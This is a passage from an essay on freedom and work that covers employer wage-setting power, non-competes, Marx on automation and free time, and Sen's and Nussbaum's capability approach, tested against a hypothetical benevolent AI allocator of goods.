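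Suppose a firm pays 100 cleaners $20 an hour each, and ε is 4. To attract one more cleaner, it must increase its workforce by 1 per cent, so it must raise pay by a quarter of 1 per cent, or 5 cents. It has to give those 5 cents to the 100 cleaners it already has, which costs $5 an hour on top of the new cleaner's $20. Hiring her is worthwhile only if she adds about $25 an hour to the firm's revenue. Economists call this addition her marginal revenue product, or MRP. A firm that maximises profit hires until

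MRP = w + w/ε,

where w is the wage. Rearranging gives

w = MRP × ε/(1 + ε).

With an MRP of $25 and an ε of 4, the wage is 25 × 4/5, or $20, and the firm keeps a fifth of what the last cleaner adds. If ε were 1, the firm would keep half. In a perfectly competitive market, ε is infinite and the worker gets the full $25, because a firm that paid a cent less would lose all its workers.

Estimates of ε are far from infinite. Cetty cites a 2018 review of the literature by Anna Sokolova and Todd Sorensen, who found strong evidence that employers set wages well below what workers add. José Azar, Steven Berry and Ioana Marinescu (2022), in *Estimating Labor Market Power*, put ε at about 5, which implies a wage roughly 17 per cent below MRP. Chen Yeh, Claudia Macaluso and Brad Hershbein (2022) found that workers at the average American manufacturing plant receive about 65 cents of each extra dollar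 they bring in, which implies an ε of a little under 2. These two estimates are too far apart to show how much the cleaner's own employer holds back, but both are inconsistent with the idea that she could leave without losing anything.

The same reasoning applies, at least roughly, to how an employer treats people. If cleaners dislike unpredictable shifts as much as a 5 per cent pay cut, a firm with an ε of 4 would lose about a fifth of them by introducing such shifts, and the rest would put up with the change.

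Cowen replies that an employer who wants more staff but does not want to raise everybody's pay can offer some workers better conditions, so even a monopsonist has a reason to give workers more freedom. Cetty objects that this assumes a competitive market with equal power on both sides, which seems unfair, since Cowen is describing an employer who can set wages. Cetty's evidence is a stronger objection. If employers routinely traded conditions against pay, workers in dangerous or unpleasant jobs would earn more to make up for it. He cites work by Peter Dorman and Les Boden showing that workers with the least bargaining power face the highest risks and get the smallest compensation for them. Cowen's employer also has a reason to please only the workers it would be costly to lose. Macedo, in *Introduction*, quotes Anderson's reply that the respect workers get is "roughly proportional to their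 market value", which for an office cleaner is low.

Losing a job can be very expensive. In *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, Steven Davis and Till von Wachter (2011) studied American men who lost established jobs in mass layoffs. Over the rest of their careers, these men lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their previous earnings if unemployment was below 6 per cent at the time, and 2.8 years if it was above 8 per cent. The cleaner would probably lose less, because she has less seniority and could wait for a good moment to quit, but she also has less to live on while she looks for another job. Cetty adds that unemployment averaged 11.9 per cent among Black Americans between 1979 and 2019, nearly twice the overall rate, so the threat of being sacked is worse for some workers than for others.

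Non-compete clauses make it harder still to leave, by barring workers from joining a rival for a certain period. Cetty cites a survey of 11,505 people by Evan Starr, J. J. Prescott and Norman Bishara, which found that 18.1 per cent were working under such a clause, equivalent to about 28 million Americans. More than 30 per cent of those workers had learned of the clause only after accepting the job. Anderson found non-competes even for sandwich makers and summer camp counsellors, who were unlikely to know many trade secrets.

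In April 2024, the Federal Trade Commission adopted a rule against nearly all non-competes, but a federal court in Texas struck it down that August, before it took effect. The commission gave up its appeal in September 2025 and said it would pursue individual employers instead. That left the matter largely to the states. California and Minnesota refuse to enforce almost all non-competes between employers and workers, while Florida passed a law in 2025 that lets employers bind some highly paid staff to non-competes for up to four years.

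The economist Michael Munger thinks employers should state their terms more clearly before people sign. That would have helped the workers who learned of their non-competes too late, but not someone whose employer changes the terms afterwards. Epic Systems, a software company, emailed its staff an agreement to take disputes over pay to private arbitration, and told them that continuing to work there would count as accepting it. The terms were clear, but employees could refuse them only by quitting. In 2018, the Supreme Court upheld agreements of this kind.

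### A voice at work or a guaranteed way out

Anderson considers four remedies: easier exit, the rule of law at work, a bill of rights for workers, and a voice in how the firm runs. She would ban most non-competes, require due process where practical, and protect what people do off duty. But she puts most weight on giving workers a voice, because she thinks that legal rights only set a minimum and that officials enforce them worst for the workers who need them most.

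Unions give workers a voice, but by the time Anderson wrote they represented only 6.6 per cent of American private-sector workers. Worker-owned firms also give workers a voice, though owners with different skills and interests find it hard to agree. Anderson is more hopeful about Germany's system of codetermination, in which workers' representatives share in running the firm. Cowen cites a study that estimated that the system reduces shareholder value by about 26 per cent. Anderson replies that if workers get more and shareholders less, this might count in favour of the system. Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining (2019) later found that giving German workers formal control rights increased investment, despite the common fear that such rights deter it. This weakens the economic objection, but it does not show how much freer the workers were.

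Other philosophers would rather make it easier for workers to quit. Jacob Levy compares firms to churches and marriages, which are "islands of unfreedom" that free people may join. Jessica Flanigan agrees that there is nothing wrong with an unequal relationship if people consent to it and can leave, and she proposes a basic income so that workers can afford to leave. Cetty answers that people can do without a church but not without a wage, and that a basic income is not coming. These are good replies to a defence of today's workplaces, but they don't work against an allocator that guarantees everyone a living, because we have assumed that everyone receives the income.

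Anderson's own reply, which does not depend on wages, is an analogy to coverture, the old law under which a wife lost her property to her husband and had to obey him. Suppose the law had kept these terms as the default, but let either spouse divorce at will and let couples contract out of the terms in advance. A few lucky women would have escaped their husbands' authority, and the rest would still have had reason to object. "Consent to an option within a set cannot justify the option set itself," she writes. She is arguing against relying on the right to change jobs. Her argument has less force if the cleaner can live decently without any employer, because an acceptable option then exists outside the set.

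But it keeps some force for people who want more from work than a living. Suppose the cleaner quits, trains and becomes a nurse, and every hospital in the city changes shifts at a day's notice. A guaranteed income lets her refuse to work at any of them, but it doesn't create a better workplace, so she would have to give up nursing. If enough nurses refused, the hospitals might change their rules, though we would need evidence from whole communities to know how far employers respond to such pressure. If she had a say in the rules, she could stay and try to change them. If her colleagues outvoted her, the income would still let her leave.

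The philosopher Niko Kolodny, another of the book's commentators, doubts that subordination at work is as serious as subordination to a state. As Macedo summarises his reasons, people can leave a workplace more easily than a country, they have more choice about which one to join, and a democratic government can regulate it. An allocator would make leaving a job much easier, but it would not increase democratic control over workplaces unless citizens also controlled the allocator.

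An allocator, then, would give workers a way to leave employment. With cash or free services, the cleaner could refuse the night shift, and her supervisor would know it. Neither would give her a seat on a works council, although an allocator could presumably require firms to set one up. Direct allocation would go further and remove most employers, but it would leave her with no other provider to turn to. This matters most if the provision comes with conditions. If the allocator made her flat depend on keeping it clean, eating well and not taking in lodgers, and would not consider her objections, it would meet both parts of Anderson's definition, and she would have less recourse than Ford's workers, who could at least look for a job at another company.

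## Marx's realm of freedom and the end of necessary work

A guaranteed income would let the cleaner leave her job, but as long as offices need human cleaners, somebody has to clean them. Socialists who follow Marx want machines to take over so much of the necessary work that everyone, not just some people, can spend most of their time as they choose.

Their main text is a page in chapter 48 of *Capital Vol. III*, which Marx drafted in the 1860s and Friedrich Engels published in 1894, after Marx's death. Marx writes that people in every kind of society must struggle with nature to stay alive. He calls this work the realm of necessity. It grows as people come to want more, but so does their power to satisfy those wants.

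Marx thinks people can have one sort of freedom even in necessary work. The "associated producers", meaning the people who do the work, can plan and control production together instead of being ruled by it as if by a blind force of nature. They can also do it with as little effort as possible and in conditions fit for human beings. But "the true realm of freedom" lies beyond necessary work, in activity people pursue for its own sake. He says its basic prerequisite is a shorter working day.

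Just before this, Marx explains how the working day could get shorter without making society poorer. He divides it into necessary labour, which produces what the workers live on, and surplus labour, which produces everything else. Suppose a twelve-hour day consists of nine hours of necessary labour and three of surplus labour. If better machines let workers produce what they live on in three hours, they can do the same three hours of surplus labour in a six-hour day. The ratio of surplus to necessary labour rises from 33⅓ to 100 per cent, although the day is half as long. Marx does not expect surplus labour to disappear, because any society needs reserves against accidents and has to provide for a growing population.

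A benevolent allocator could give people one of the two freedoms in this passage without the other. If it ran every farm and factory by itself, the cleaner would have all her hours free, but she and her neighbours would have no control over production. Marx did not consider this case, since he assumed that people would always have to do some of the work. But his reason for wanting common control would still apply, because people who depend on a system for their food can be at its mercy whether or not they work in it.

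### Machines and free time

Marx had written more about machines in the *Grundrisse*, notebooks from 1857 and 1858 that he never published. In the pages known as *The Fragment on Machines*, he describes a factory as an automatic system in which the machine has the skill and the worker stands beside it as "watchman and regulator". Output then depends less on how long people work than on the state of science and technology, so hours of labour stop being a sensible measure of wealth. Marx proposes to measure it by disposable time instead. He quotes an 1821 pamphlet, according to which a nation is truly wealthy when its people work six hours a day rather than twelve.

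Marx did not think capitalism could make this change. A firm buys machines to reduce the labour that each product takes, but on his theory its profit comes from surplus labour, so it uses the time it saves to get more surplus labour out of its workers. He claims that the most advanced machinery makes people work longer than the crudest tools did, and that everyone's free time will grow only when workers control their own surplus labour. He blames the owners, not the machines. A machine makes a worker dependent, where a hand tool made him independent, only because he works for a wage on a machine that someone else owns.

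This did badly as a forecast. The economic historians Michael Huberman and Chris Minns estimate that full-time workers in the industrial countries worked around 3,000 hours a year in 1870, and in most of those countries the figure is now well under 2,000. Hours fell without the change of ownership that Marx thought necessary, though he could answer that workers got much of the reduction through unions and legislation, against their employers' wishes.

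*Marx against Marx*, a critical study of the fragment, warns against building too much on it. The fragment is mainly about fixed capital, such as machinery, and the study finds its treatment of labour narrow and inconsistent with the rest of Marx's thought. But Marx expresses the hope for free time again in *Capital*, so it does not depend on the fragment alone.

### Whether work itself can be free

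Elsewhere in the *Grundrisse*, Marx attacks Adam Smith for treating labour as a sacrifice of rest, freedom and happiness. He replies that a healthy person also needs a normal amount of work, and that overcoming obstacles is itself liberating. His example is composing music, which is free but also "the most damned seriousness". He grants that Smith was right about slaves, serfs and wage workers, whose work is forced on them from outside. But he thinks even factory work could become free if people did it as a shared, scientific activity, directing natural forces rather than just adding their muscle to them.

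This is hard to reconcile with *Capital*, where true freedom begins only after the necessary work is done. John Plamenatz, G. A. Cohen and others concluded that Marx grew gloomier about work as he got older. Kandiyali (2014) argues in *Freedom and Necessity in Marx's Account of Communism* that Marx went back and forth all his life. In his 1844 notes on the economist James Mill, Marx imagined a worker who enjoys both making something and knowing that it meets another person's need. In manuscripts from the same year, he wrote that human beings truly produce only when free from physical need. The *Grundrisse* contains both ideas. In *Critique of the Gotha Programme*, written in 1875, about a decade after he drafted the passage in *Capital*, he looked forward to a society in which labour would be "life's prime want".

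On Kandiyali's reading of the passage in *Capital*, people who control necessary work together have self-determination, so that work is not unfree. But they find self-realisation, the development of their distinctively human powers, only in their own time.

According to *Capital*, an allocator that did all the necessary work would relieve people of a burden. According to the notes on Mill, it would also deprive them of something valuable, because part of the value of work is that somebody needs it. The cleaner would probably not miss emptying bins at two in the morning. But suppose she had become a nurse, and machines nursed better than she could. She might still be allowed to sit with patients, but they would no longer need her skill.

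### Sharing out the product

In the *Critique of the Gotha Programme*, Marx describes two ways for a communist society to distribute goods. At first, society sets aside what it needs for new equipment, insurance, administration, schools, health services and people who cannot work. Each worker then gets a certificate for the hours she has worked, and exchanges it for goods that took the same number of hours to make. Marx finds this fairer than capitalism but still defective. A stronger worker can earn more, and a worker with several children has to share the same pay among more people.

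In a "higher phase", once wealth is abundant and people want to work, society can adopt a different principle: "From each according to his ability, to each according to his needs!" An allocator with fully automated production could start with this principle, since there would be no hours of work to certify. But it would not need anyone's ability, so only the second half of the slogan would guide it. Marx does not say who decides what a person needs. The cleaner might say she needs to see her sister every week, and the allocator might judge that once a month is enough.

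G. A. Cohen came to think that Marx had relied on abundance to avoid such questions. In *Self-Ownership, Freedom, and Equality* (1995), he called abundance a technological fix. If there is plenty of everything, nobody has to go without, and a socialist does not need a theory of who should. If people also want to work, nobody has to ask whether the talented owe others anything. Cohen thought the limits of the planet had made such abundance unlikely, so socialists had to argue for equality under scarcity, which Marx had thought hopeless.

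This seems right, and it applies to the allocator too. Even with full automation, it would have to share out the best flats and a limited amount of land and energy. To do that it needs a principle of justice, which benevolence does not supply, since a benevolent allocator wishes all the applicants well.

### Who would control the machines

Marx thought it a mistake to put the main stress on distribution. He argued that who gets what follows from who owns the means of production. Later writers who took up his hope for free time disagree most about this.

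The French philosopher André Gorz stayed closest to *Capital*. In *Farewell to the Working Class* (1980), he argued that workers could not make large-scale industry their own even by managing it, because it is too complex and specialised for anyone to grasp as a whole. He wanted society to plan this part of the economy, make it efficient and keep it small. The state would be in charge of the big machines, and neighbourhoods would have workshops and tools for whatever people wanted to make themselves.

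Gorz long opposed an income for people who did none of the necessary work. In *Paths to Paradise* (1983), he suggested that each person should do about 20,000 hours of this work in a lifetime, or ten years full-time, in return for a lifelong income. He feared that people whom society paid but did not need would have no real claim on it. By the late 1990s, he had changed his mind and supported an unconditional income, partly because he thought, as Marx argues in the fragment, that hours were ceasing to measure what people contribute.

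*Inventing the Future* (2015), by Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams, demands full automation, a shorter working week, a basic income and a weaker work ethic. They call their ideal "synthetic freedom", which is close to substantive freedom. If the income were high enough to live on, workers could refuse bad jobs, and employers would have to improve those jobs or automate them. Srnicek and Williams want democratic control over the direction of research, but they say much less about who should own the resulting machines.

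Aaron Bastani is more definite in *Fully Automated Luxury Communism* (2019). He expects solar power, automation, gene editing and asteroid mining to make most goods extremely cheap, unless owners keep prices up by restricting access. He prefers free housing, transport, education, health care and information to a basic income. He also wants local governments to buy from worker-owned firms and public banks to lend to them. Control would therefore be divided among the state, councils and cooperatives rather than given to a single allocator.

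In *Beyond Redistribution*, Liu shows what goes wrong if reformers leave this question out. Owners choose which tasks to automate, and for their own reasons. Shops, for example, brought in self-checkout machines to cut labour costs by making customers do the work. If the state promises to support everyone who loses a job, firms can automate still more aggressively and leave the public to pay for the consequences. Liu accepts that a basic income could reduce inequality, but it would leave workers asking for a share of the gains with no say over the technology. That share might also be small. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed a fund financed by taxes on land and companies, which was projected to pay each person only $13,500 a year after ten years.

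### Benanav on stagnation

The economic historian Aaron Benanav thinks that people who expect machines to end work have misunderstood the labour market. In *Automation and the Future of Work* (2020), he agrees with them that there are too few good jobs, but he denies that automation is the cause. His argument uses a simple piece of accounting:

employment growth ≈ output growth − productivity growth,

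where productivity is output per worker. If output grows by 3 per cent a year and productivity by 2 per cent, employment grows by about 1 per cent. It could stop growing because productivity growth rose to 3 per cent, which is what we would expect if machines were rapidly replacing workers. It could also stop because output growth fell to 2 per cent. Benanav argues that the second is what happened. Productivity growth in the rich countries has slowed since the 1970s, but output growth has slowed even more, because too many countries built up manufacturing for the same world market and no other industry took over as an engine of growth.

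This is a good reason not to blame machines for the weak demand for labour before 2020. It doesn't show what AI will do later, and it doesn't affect a thought experiment in which machines already do all the work. But it matters to anyone who supports the allocator because she thinks only full automation can free people from want. Benanav believes people could guarantee everyone the basics much sooner by sharing out the necessary work that remains.

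More recently, in two essays titled *Beyond Capitalism*, published in *New Left Review* in 2025, he proposes a "multi-criterial" economy. It would judge investments by several goals, such as sustainability and the quality of work, whereas capitalist firms judge them mainly by profit. No formula can add these goals together, so he wants people to weigh them through democratic institutions. An AI allocator could perhaps work out that one plan would give a town cleaner air and another cheaper steel. On Benanav's view, it could not calculate which plan was better, so the townspeople would still have to choose.

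### Work and purpose

The cleaner might also miss having a job. Around 1930, Marienthal, a village near Vienna, lost the textile factory that employed most of its people. The social psychologist Marie Jahoda studied the village with Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel and found that people did less with their free time after losing their jobs, even though they had more of it. They borrowed about half as many library books as before. Men walked more slowly down the main street and kept stopping.

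Jahoda later argued that a job gives people five things besides money. It structures their day, brings them into contact with people outside the family, involves them in a common purpose, gives them a recognised place in society and keeps them active. She accepted that clubs or churches could provide some of these, but doubted that any other institution provided all five, along with a reason to turn up as compelling as the need to earn a living.

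Marienthal is weak evidence about life under an allocator, because its people were very poor as well as unemployed. Their relief payments were small and eventually ran out, so we can't tell how much of their apathy came from losing the work and how much from losing the wage. A recent Austrian job guarantee bears on this more directly. The people of Marienthal also lived in a country that still judged people by their jobs. And some jobs provide little of what Jahoda lists, such as the cleaner's, which gives her little company and no settled day.

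But if Jahoda is right and people would not replace what work had given them, the allocator would make them less happy but not necessarily less free, since nobody would stop them from reading or joining a choir. They would lose freedom, mainly in the positive sense, if living without any routine made them less able to make plans and act on them.

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom extends the worry beyond jobs. Under what he calls shallow redundancy, machines would replace only paid work, and people could still garden, train for marathons and bring up children. Under deep redundancy, technology would remove the practical reason for these activities too. A drug could make someone as fit as months of training would, and a machine might look after her children better than she could. She could still train and care for them herself, but she would know that her effort wasn't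 needed to get the same results.

Bostrom suggests that people could give themselves artificial purposes, as they do in games, where players accept rules that forbid the easy way to win. Some purposes would also require a particular person's effort. If the cleaner's sister wants a scarf that the cleaner has knitted by hand, no machine can make it. Marx might have found this inadequate, since he rejected the utopian socialist Charles Fourier's idea that labour could become play. But his own example of really free work was composing, which is difficult and absorbing even when nobody needs the music.

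### What full automation does to the case against markets

Full automation is a long way off in 2026. Most working-age adults in rich countries still live on wages, and economists have found no general loss of jobs to AI. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen studied American payroll records and found the clearest losses among workers in their early twenties in the occupations most exposed to AI.

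If machines could do everything but private owners still held them, however, the complaints about employers would no longer apply. The cleaner would have no supervisor, and nobody would be subject to private government at work. Everyone would be out of Cohen's locked room, though not by choice, and those who owned nothing would have no income.

Marx saw a version of this danger. In the *Grundrisse*, he calls the free worker a "virtual pauper", because the worker can earn a living only while an employer has a use for him. Otherwise he survives "through the mercy of others". Marx credits the economist David Ricardo with observing that the amount of grain in a country makes no difference to a worker who has no job. A fully automated economy could likewise produce more than enough food for the cleaner and give her no claim to any of it.

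She would also lose her main way of pressing for a share. Hale's point that workers can coerce employers too would no longer hold, because owners whose machines need no workers can ignore a strike. People without property might still have votes, but they would have to rely on politics alone for gains that once came partly from refusing to work.

The argument about money, however, becomes stronger. Today, a defender of the market can tell the woman on the platform to get a job and save up for the fare to Glasgow. If nobody needed her labour, she could travel only if someone chose to give her the money or the state forced them to. Even Berlin accepted that a man-made economic system could take away a poor man's freedom to earn. In the *Critique of the Gotha Programme*, Marx wrote that people who own nothing but their labour power can work, and therefore live, only with the owners' permission.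 Under full automation, the owners would have no reason to give that permission.

All this counts against a market in which a few people own the machines, but not against every market. *Post-Labor Economics* (2025), a review that has not been peer-reviewed, lists several other arrangements, including cooperatives and public ownership with a dividend for every citizen. If the cleaner had an equal share in the machines and could not sell or lose it, she could buy her own ticket. A defender of the allocator therefore has to show that people would be freer under it than in such a market. In that comparison, the loss of bargaining power also counts against the allocator. It would need the cleaner's labour no more than private owners would, so if it cut what it gave her, she would have nothing to withhold in return.

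## Measuring real options with the capability approach

To say whether people would be freer under an allocator than in a market where everyone owned a share of the machines, we need to compare what they could do in each. The economist Amartya Sen proposed comparing people's capabilities. A capability is a real opportunity to achieve a functioning, which is something a person does or is, such as being well fed or taking part in public life. Comparing incomes or satisfaction is not enough, because people with the same income can have very different lives open to them, and some people are content with very little.

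### From goods to capabilities

Sen formalized the capability approach in *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), and Basu and López-Calva go through his notation in *Functionings and Capabilities* (2002). Let xᵢ be the list of goods that person i has, such as a bicycle and ten loaves of bread. The function c turns goods into their characteristics. A bicycle provides transport and bread provides calories, whoever owns them.

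What a person gets out of these characteristics depends on her body, her skills and her surroundings, and also on what she decides to do with them. Sen writes fᵢ for one way in which person i could use them, and Fᵢ for the set of all the ways open to her. Once she has picked one, her functionings are

bᵢ = fᵢ(c(xᵢ)).

So bᵢ is a second list, of what she does and is rather than what she owns. If two people each own a bicycle and one has a disability that stops her from riding far, they have the same xᵢ and c(xᵢ) but different Fᵢ.

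People can usually choose their goods too. Xᵢ is the set of all the bundles of goods that person i could have, for example everything she could buy with her income. Her capability set is then

Qᵢ = {bᵢ : bᵢ = fᵢ(c(xᵢ)) for some fᵢ in Fᵢ and some xᵢ in Xᵢ}.

A person's capability set contains every combination of functionings she could achieve with some bundle of goods she can get and some way of using it. She will live only one of these combinations, but the others matter as well. Basu and López-Calva point out that if a man in Poland never goes to Florida, we also need to know whether he preferred to stay at home, lacked the money or failed to get a visa.

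Sen also uses a valuation function, vᵢ, which turns a list of functionings into a single number that measures how well the person is doing. He does not say what this function should be, and *Sen on well being* (2011) describes the choice of relative values as one of the central problems of the approach.

The political theorist Susan Okin objected that Sen stretches the word "freedom" by applying it to things like health and nourishment. Sen (2005), in *Human Rights and Capabilities*, replies that being well nourished is not a freedom, but being able to choose whether to be well nourished is. When Gandhi fasted in protest against British rule, he was as hungry as a famine victim, but he could have eaten. This answers Okin's objection as long as we distinguish the functioning (being well nourished) from the capability (being able to choose it). An allocator that feeds everyone guarantees the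 functioning, but it must also let people refuse the food to give them the capability.

In *Sen's Capability Approach and the Many Spaces of Human Well-being*, Clark used a survey of what ordinary South Africans considered a good life, and concluded that the lines between goods, functionings and happiness are less sharp than Sen implies.

### Equal incomes and a wheelchair

Suppose an allocator pays the same income to the cleaner and to her neighbour, who uses a wheelchair. All the figures in this example are invented. After rent and food, each has $100 a week for visiting friends and taking evening classes, and each has time for at most seven outings. The cleaner goes by bus, which costs $5 there and back, and a class costs another $20. She can therefore afford any combination of n visits and k classes for which

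5n + 25k ≤ 100.

For example, she could take three classes and make four visits, or make seven visits and take no classes.

The buses have no ramps, so a bus ticket does nothing for her neighbour, however she tries to use it. She has to take an adapted taxi, which costs $25 there and back. She also spends $15 a week on maintaining her wheelchair, which leaves her with $85, so her limit is

25n + 45k ≤ 85.

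She could make three visits, or take one class and make one visit, but no more than that. If we include staying at home all week, the cleaner has 27 combinations to choose from and her neighbour has six.

To give the neighbour every combination the cleaner has, the allocator must cover the one that would cost her most, which is three classes and four visits. That comes to 3 × $45 + 4 × $25 = $235, or $250 with the wheelchair, so she needs $150 a week more than the cleaner. Their capability sets would still differ slightly, because with $235 for outings she could take five classes, one more than the cleaner can afford.

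The allocator could instead put ramps on the buses. The neighbour would then pay the same fares as the cleaner and need only $15 extra, and their sets would be the same. The ramps would save $135 a week in cash for each wheelchair user. If forty wheelchair users lived along the routes, ramps would be cheaper as long as they cost less than $5,400 a week to fit and maintain.

The allocator's task is harder if it has no extra money and must divide $200 between the two women. Basu and López-Calva describe a model by the economist Carmen Herrero, in which a planner divides a fixed stock of goods so that the person with the least capability has as much as possible. If the planner measures capability by the number of visits each woman could make, she might give the cleaner $30 and the neighbour $170, so that each could make six. But the neighbour could then take three classes and the cleaner only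 one. If the planner counts classes instead, she might give them $60 and $140, so that each could take two, but then the neighbour could make fewer visits. Herrero avoids this problem by assuming an index that already gives every capability set a number, which a real allocator would first have to find or construct.

### What the allocator would have to know

In this example, the allocator needs to know about the wheelchair, the taxi fares and the buses. Sen lists four reasons why people with the same means can have different opportunities. People differ in their health and abilities, in the public services and help from neighbours available to them, in their climate and exposure to crime and disease, and in what they need to meet the standards of those around them. The fourth reason comes from Adam Smith, who observed that the Greeks and Romans lived comfortably without linen shirts, but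 a labourer in Smith's day would be ashamed to go out without one.

Philosophers call these influences conversion factors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* sorts them into personal, sociopolitical and environmental conditions. Some are much easier to record than others. An allocator could survey every bus in the city and still might not learn that the neighbour avoids the college because the other students stare at her.

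Most of a capability set consists of things the person never does. Silva-Leander's *Measuring Freedom* calls these opportunities unobservable and counterfactual. If a woman stays home all week, her spending does not show whether she could not afford a taxi or preferred to stay in.

Asking more questions would help, but people may not want to answer them. In *Welfare for the 21st century* (Economics for Inclusive Prosperity, 2026), the economists Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner say one advantage of a universal basic income is that administrators need not watch or control recipients. An allocator that matched each person's income to her capabilities would lose part of this advantage. Ramps are better in this respect because the allocator can install them without knowing who will use them. So it seems best to change the surroundings where possible and to ask about individuals only where that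 is not enough.

### Counting options

The cleaner was easy to compare with her neighbour because the cleaner could do everything her neighbour could do and more. An allocator and a market will seldom be so easy to compare, since each offers options that the other does not.

Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proved that three plausible axioms force us to judge freedom of choice by simply counting options. In everyday terms, the axioms are:

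1. Any two menus with only one option each give the same freedom.
2. A menu with two options gives more freedom than a menu with only one of them.
3. If we add the same new option to two menus, or remove the same option from both, their ranking stays the same.

Suppose the options are jobs. By (1), a menu with only nursing ranks equal to a menu with only plumbing. By (3), we can add teaching to both, so nursing and teaching rank equal to plumbing and teaching. In the same way, teaching alone ranks equal to driving alone, so plumbing and teaching rank equal to plumbing and driving. It follows that nursing and teaching rank equal to plumbing and driving, although the two menus have no job in common. Repeating these steps shows that all menus of the same length rank equal. By (2), nursing and teaching together rank above nursing alone. Adding driving to both menus shows that three jobs rank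 above two, and so on, so a longer menu always ranks above a shorter one.

Pattanaik and Xu themselves call this principle naive. An allocator could satisfy it by offering the cleaner forty nearly identical bars of soap. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, tests which axiom is responsible by weakening the others. Suppose we require only that adding an option never reduces freedom, and drop the part of (3) about removing options. The ranking must still count options, count them up to some limit, or treat all menus as equal. So the problem comes mainly from (1), which ranks a menu containing only nursing no higher than one containing only a job the cleaner would hate.

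Sen attacked the result in *Welfare, Preference and Freedom* (1991). He argued that if we only count options, someone choosing among three she finds bad, awful and gruesome is as free as someone choosing among three she finds good, excellent and superb. He concluded that we cannot judge how much freedom a menu gives a person without considering how she values its options.

Economists have usually done this by valuing a menu at the value of its best option. This overcorrects by ignoring every other option. If nursing is the cleaner's favourite job, a menu with only nursing on it would be as good as one with every job in the city.

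Foster describes a compromise for people who do not yet know what they will want. Suppose the cleaner may come to prefer either nursing or plumbing. One menu gives her at least as much "effective freedom" as another if its best option is at least as good whichever preference she develops. A menu with both jobs then gives her more effective freedom than a menu with only one, while adding a job she would never choose makes no difference. This method cannot rank many pairs of menus, such as nursing alone and plumbing alone. But it suits a lifelong guarantee better than the other two methods, because people's wishes change over a lifetime in ways that neither they nor an allocator can fully predict.

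### Adaptive preferences

People form adaptive preferences by adjusting their wishes to what they can get. These preferences are a problem for any ranking that relies on what people want. The philosopher Jon Elster illustrated them with the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour.

Sen has often cited a survey from Singur, near Calcutta, in 1944, the year after the great Bengal famine. In it, 48.5 per cent of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5 per cent of widows. Widows were among the most deprived people in Bengal, so it is hard to believe they were so much healthier. Sen's explanation is that the widows had learned not to expect much.

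Martha Nussbaum, the American philosopher who did most to develop the approach after Sen, describes a similar case in *Women and Human Development* (2000). Jayamma, a labourer in Kerala, carried bricks at a kiln where women earned less than men for heavier work and had no chance of promotion. She did not protest, because she took this to be how things were.

A person might adapt to an allocator in the same way. If it never supplied pianos, the cleaner might stop wanting one and then honestly report in a survey that she was fully satisfied. We would learn little from her answer about whether her options were good.

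An adjustment of this kind can be sensible rather than a sign of deprivation, as when a climber injures her knee and takes up chess. And if an allocator may dismiss what people say they want because circumstances have shaped those wants, it can dismiss any objection they make, which is close to what Berlin feared. Although Jayamma's silence did not excuse her employer for underpaying her, it would not have given an official the right to pick a new job for her. It is safer to widen people's options, let them see how others live, and then ask them again what they want.

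### Nussbaum's list and Sen's refusal

Nussbaum specifies in advance which capabilities everyone must have. She lists ten central ones: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation with other people; relations with other species; play; and control over one's environment. In her view, governments must secure a threshold level of each for every citizen. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach*, she wants constitutions to guarantee them. People remain free not to use these capabilities. Advicenow's *Capabilities as fundamental entitlements* notes that the list is open to revision.

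An allocator that kept everyone housed, fed and healthy would secure only the first few capabilities on this list. Practical reason includes planning one's own life. Control over one's environment includes taking part in politics, holding property, and seeking work on equal terms with others. Direct allocation would therefore fail if it abolished private property or kept citizens out of its decisions, however well it met their material needs. Ratti and Graves (2025), in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, quote Nussbaum's remark that a society that overrides such liberties gives its members "a merely animal level of satisfaction". They also observe that it is unclear where her thresholds lie, which an allocator would need to know.

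Sen names some important capabilities, such as being well nourished, free from disease, educated and able to move about, but he refuses to fix one complete list, with weights, for every society and purpose. He thinks the right list depends on what we want it for, and that if theorists settle the list on their own, citizens lose the chance to discuss what belongs on it.

Jansson (2016), in *Sen's Perfectionist 'Reason To Value'*, doubts that Sen can stay as neutral as he would like, because she argues that his procedure of reflective scrutiny already depends on perfectionist assumptions, meaning assumptions about what makes a life good. If she is right, Sen and Nussbaum differ less than they seem to, because both begin with some view of the good life, though Nussbaum states more of hers.

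Nussbaum would give an allocator a set of minimum standards, and the cleaner could complain if it failed to meet one. Sen would instead require it to work from priorities that citizens had debated and could change. Fixed standards might keep an allocator supplying what people needed fifty years ago, but without them a majority might vote to stop paying for the neighbour's taxis. It seems sensible to combine the two approaches, with a minimum that a majority cannot easily remove and public discussion of everything above it.

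### Who makes the choice

So far we have measured what Sen calls the opportunity aspect of freedom, which concerns what a person is able to achieve. He distinguishes it from the process aspect, which concerns how things come about, including whether she makes the choice herself.

In Sen's example, Natasha decides to go out for the evening. If the authorities force her to stay in and polish other people's shoes, they violate her freedom in two ways, because she is under orders and is doing something she would not have chosen. If they order her to go out, she does what she had planned, but they still violate her freedom, mainly in its process aspect.

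Sen says that capabilities cannot deal adequately with the fairness of a process. Given equally good care, women tend to live longer than men, so an allocator that aimed only to equalise the capability to live long would have a reason to give women worse care. Sen thinks fairness in the process could rightly override that reason.

*Development as Freedom* applies the same distinction to markets. Sen separates a culmination outcome, which is the end result alone, from a comprehensive outcome, which includes how people reached it. In his example, a dictator who copies the results of a market produces the same culmination outcome but a different comprehensive one. Sen adds that we need not justify the freedom to exchange words, goods or gifts by its distant good effects, because such exchange is part of how people live together. A ban on swapping would take this freedom from the cleaner and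 her neighbour, even if swapping a lamp for a chair would get neither of them anything better than the allocator would have supplied.

Suppose an allocator gives the cleaner excellent health, a nursing post, a flat near her sister and good company, but chooses all of it for her and lets her change nothing. Her list of functionings, bᵢ, may be better than any she would have reached alone, but her capability set has shrunk to that one list. If we count options, she has one. Her effective freedom also falls if she could otherwise have had other lives and might have come to prefer one of them. We would see no loss only if we judged the set solely by its best option.

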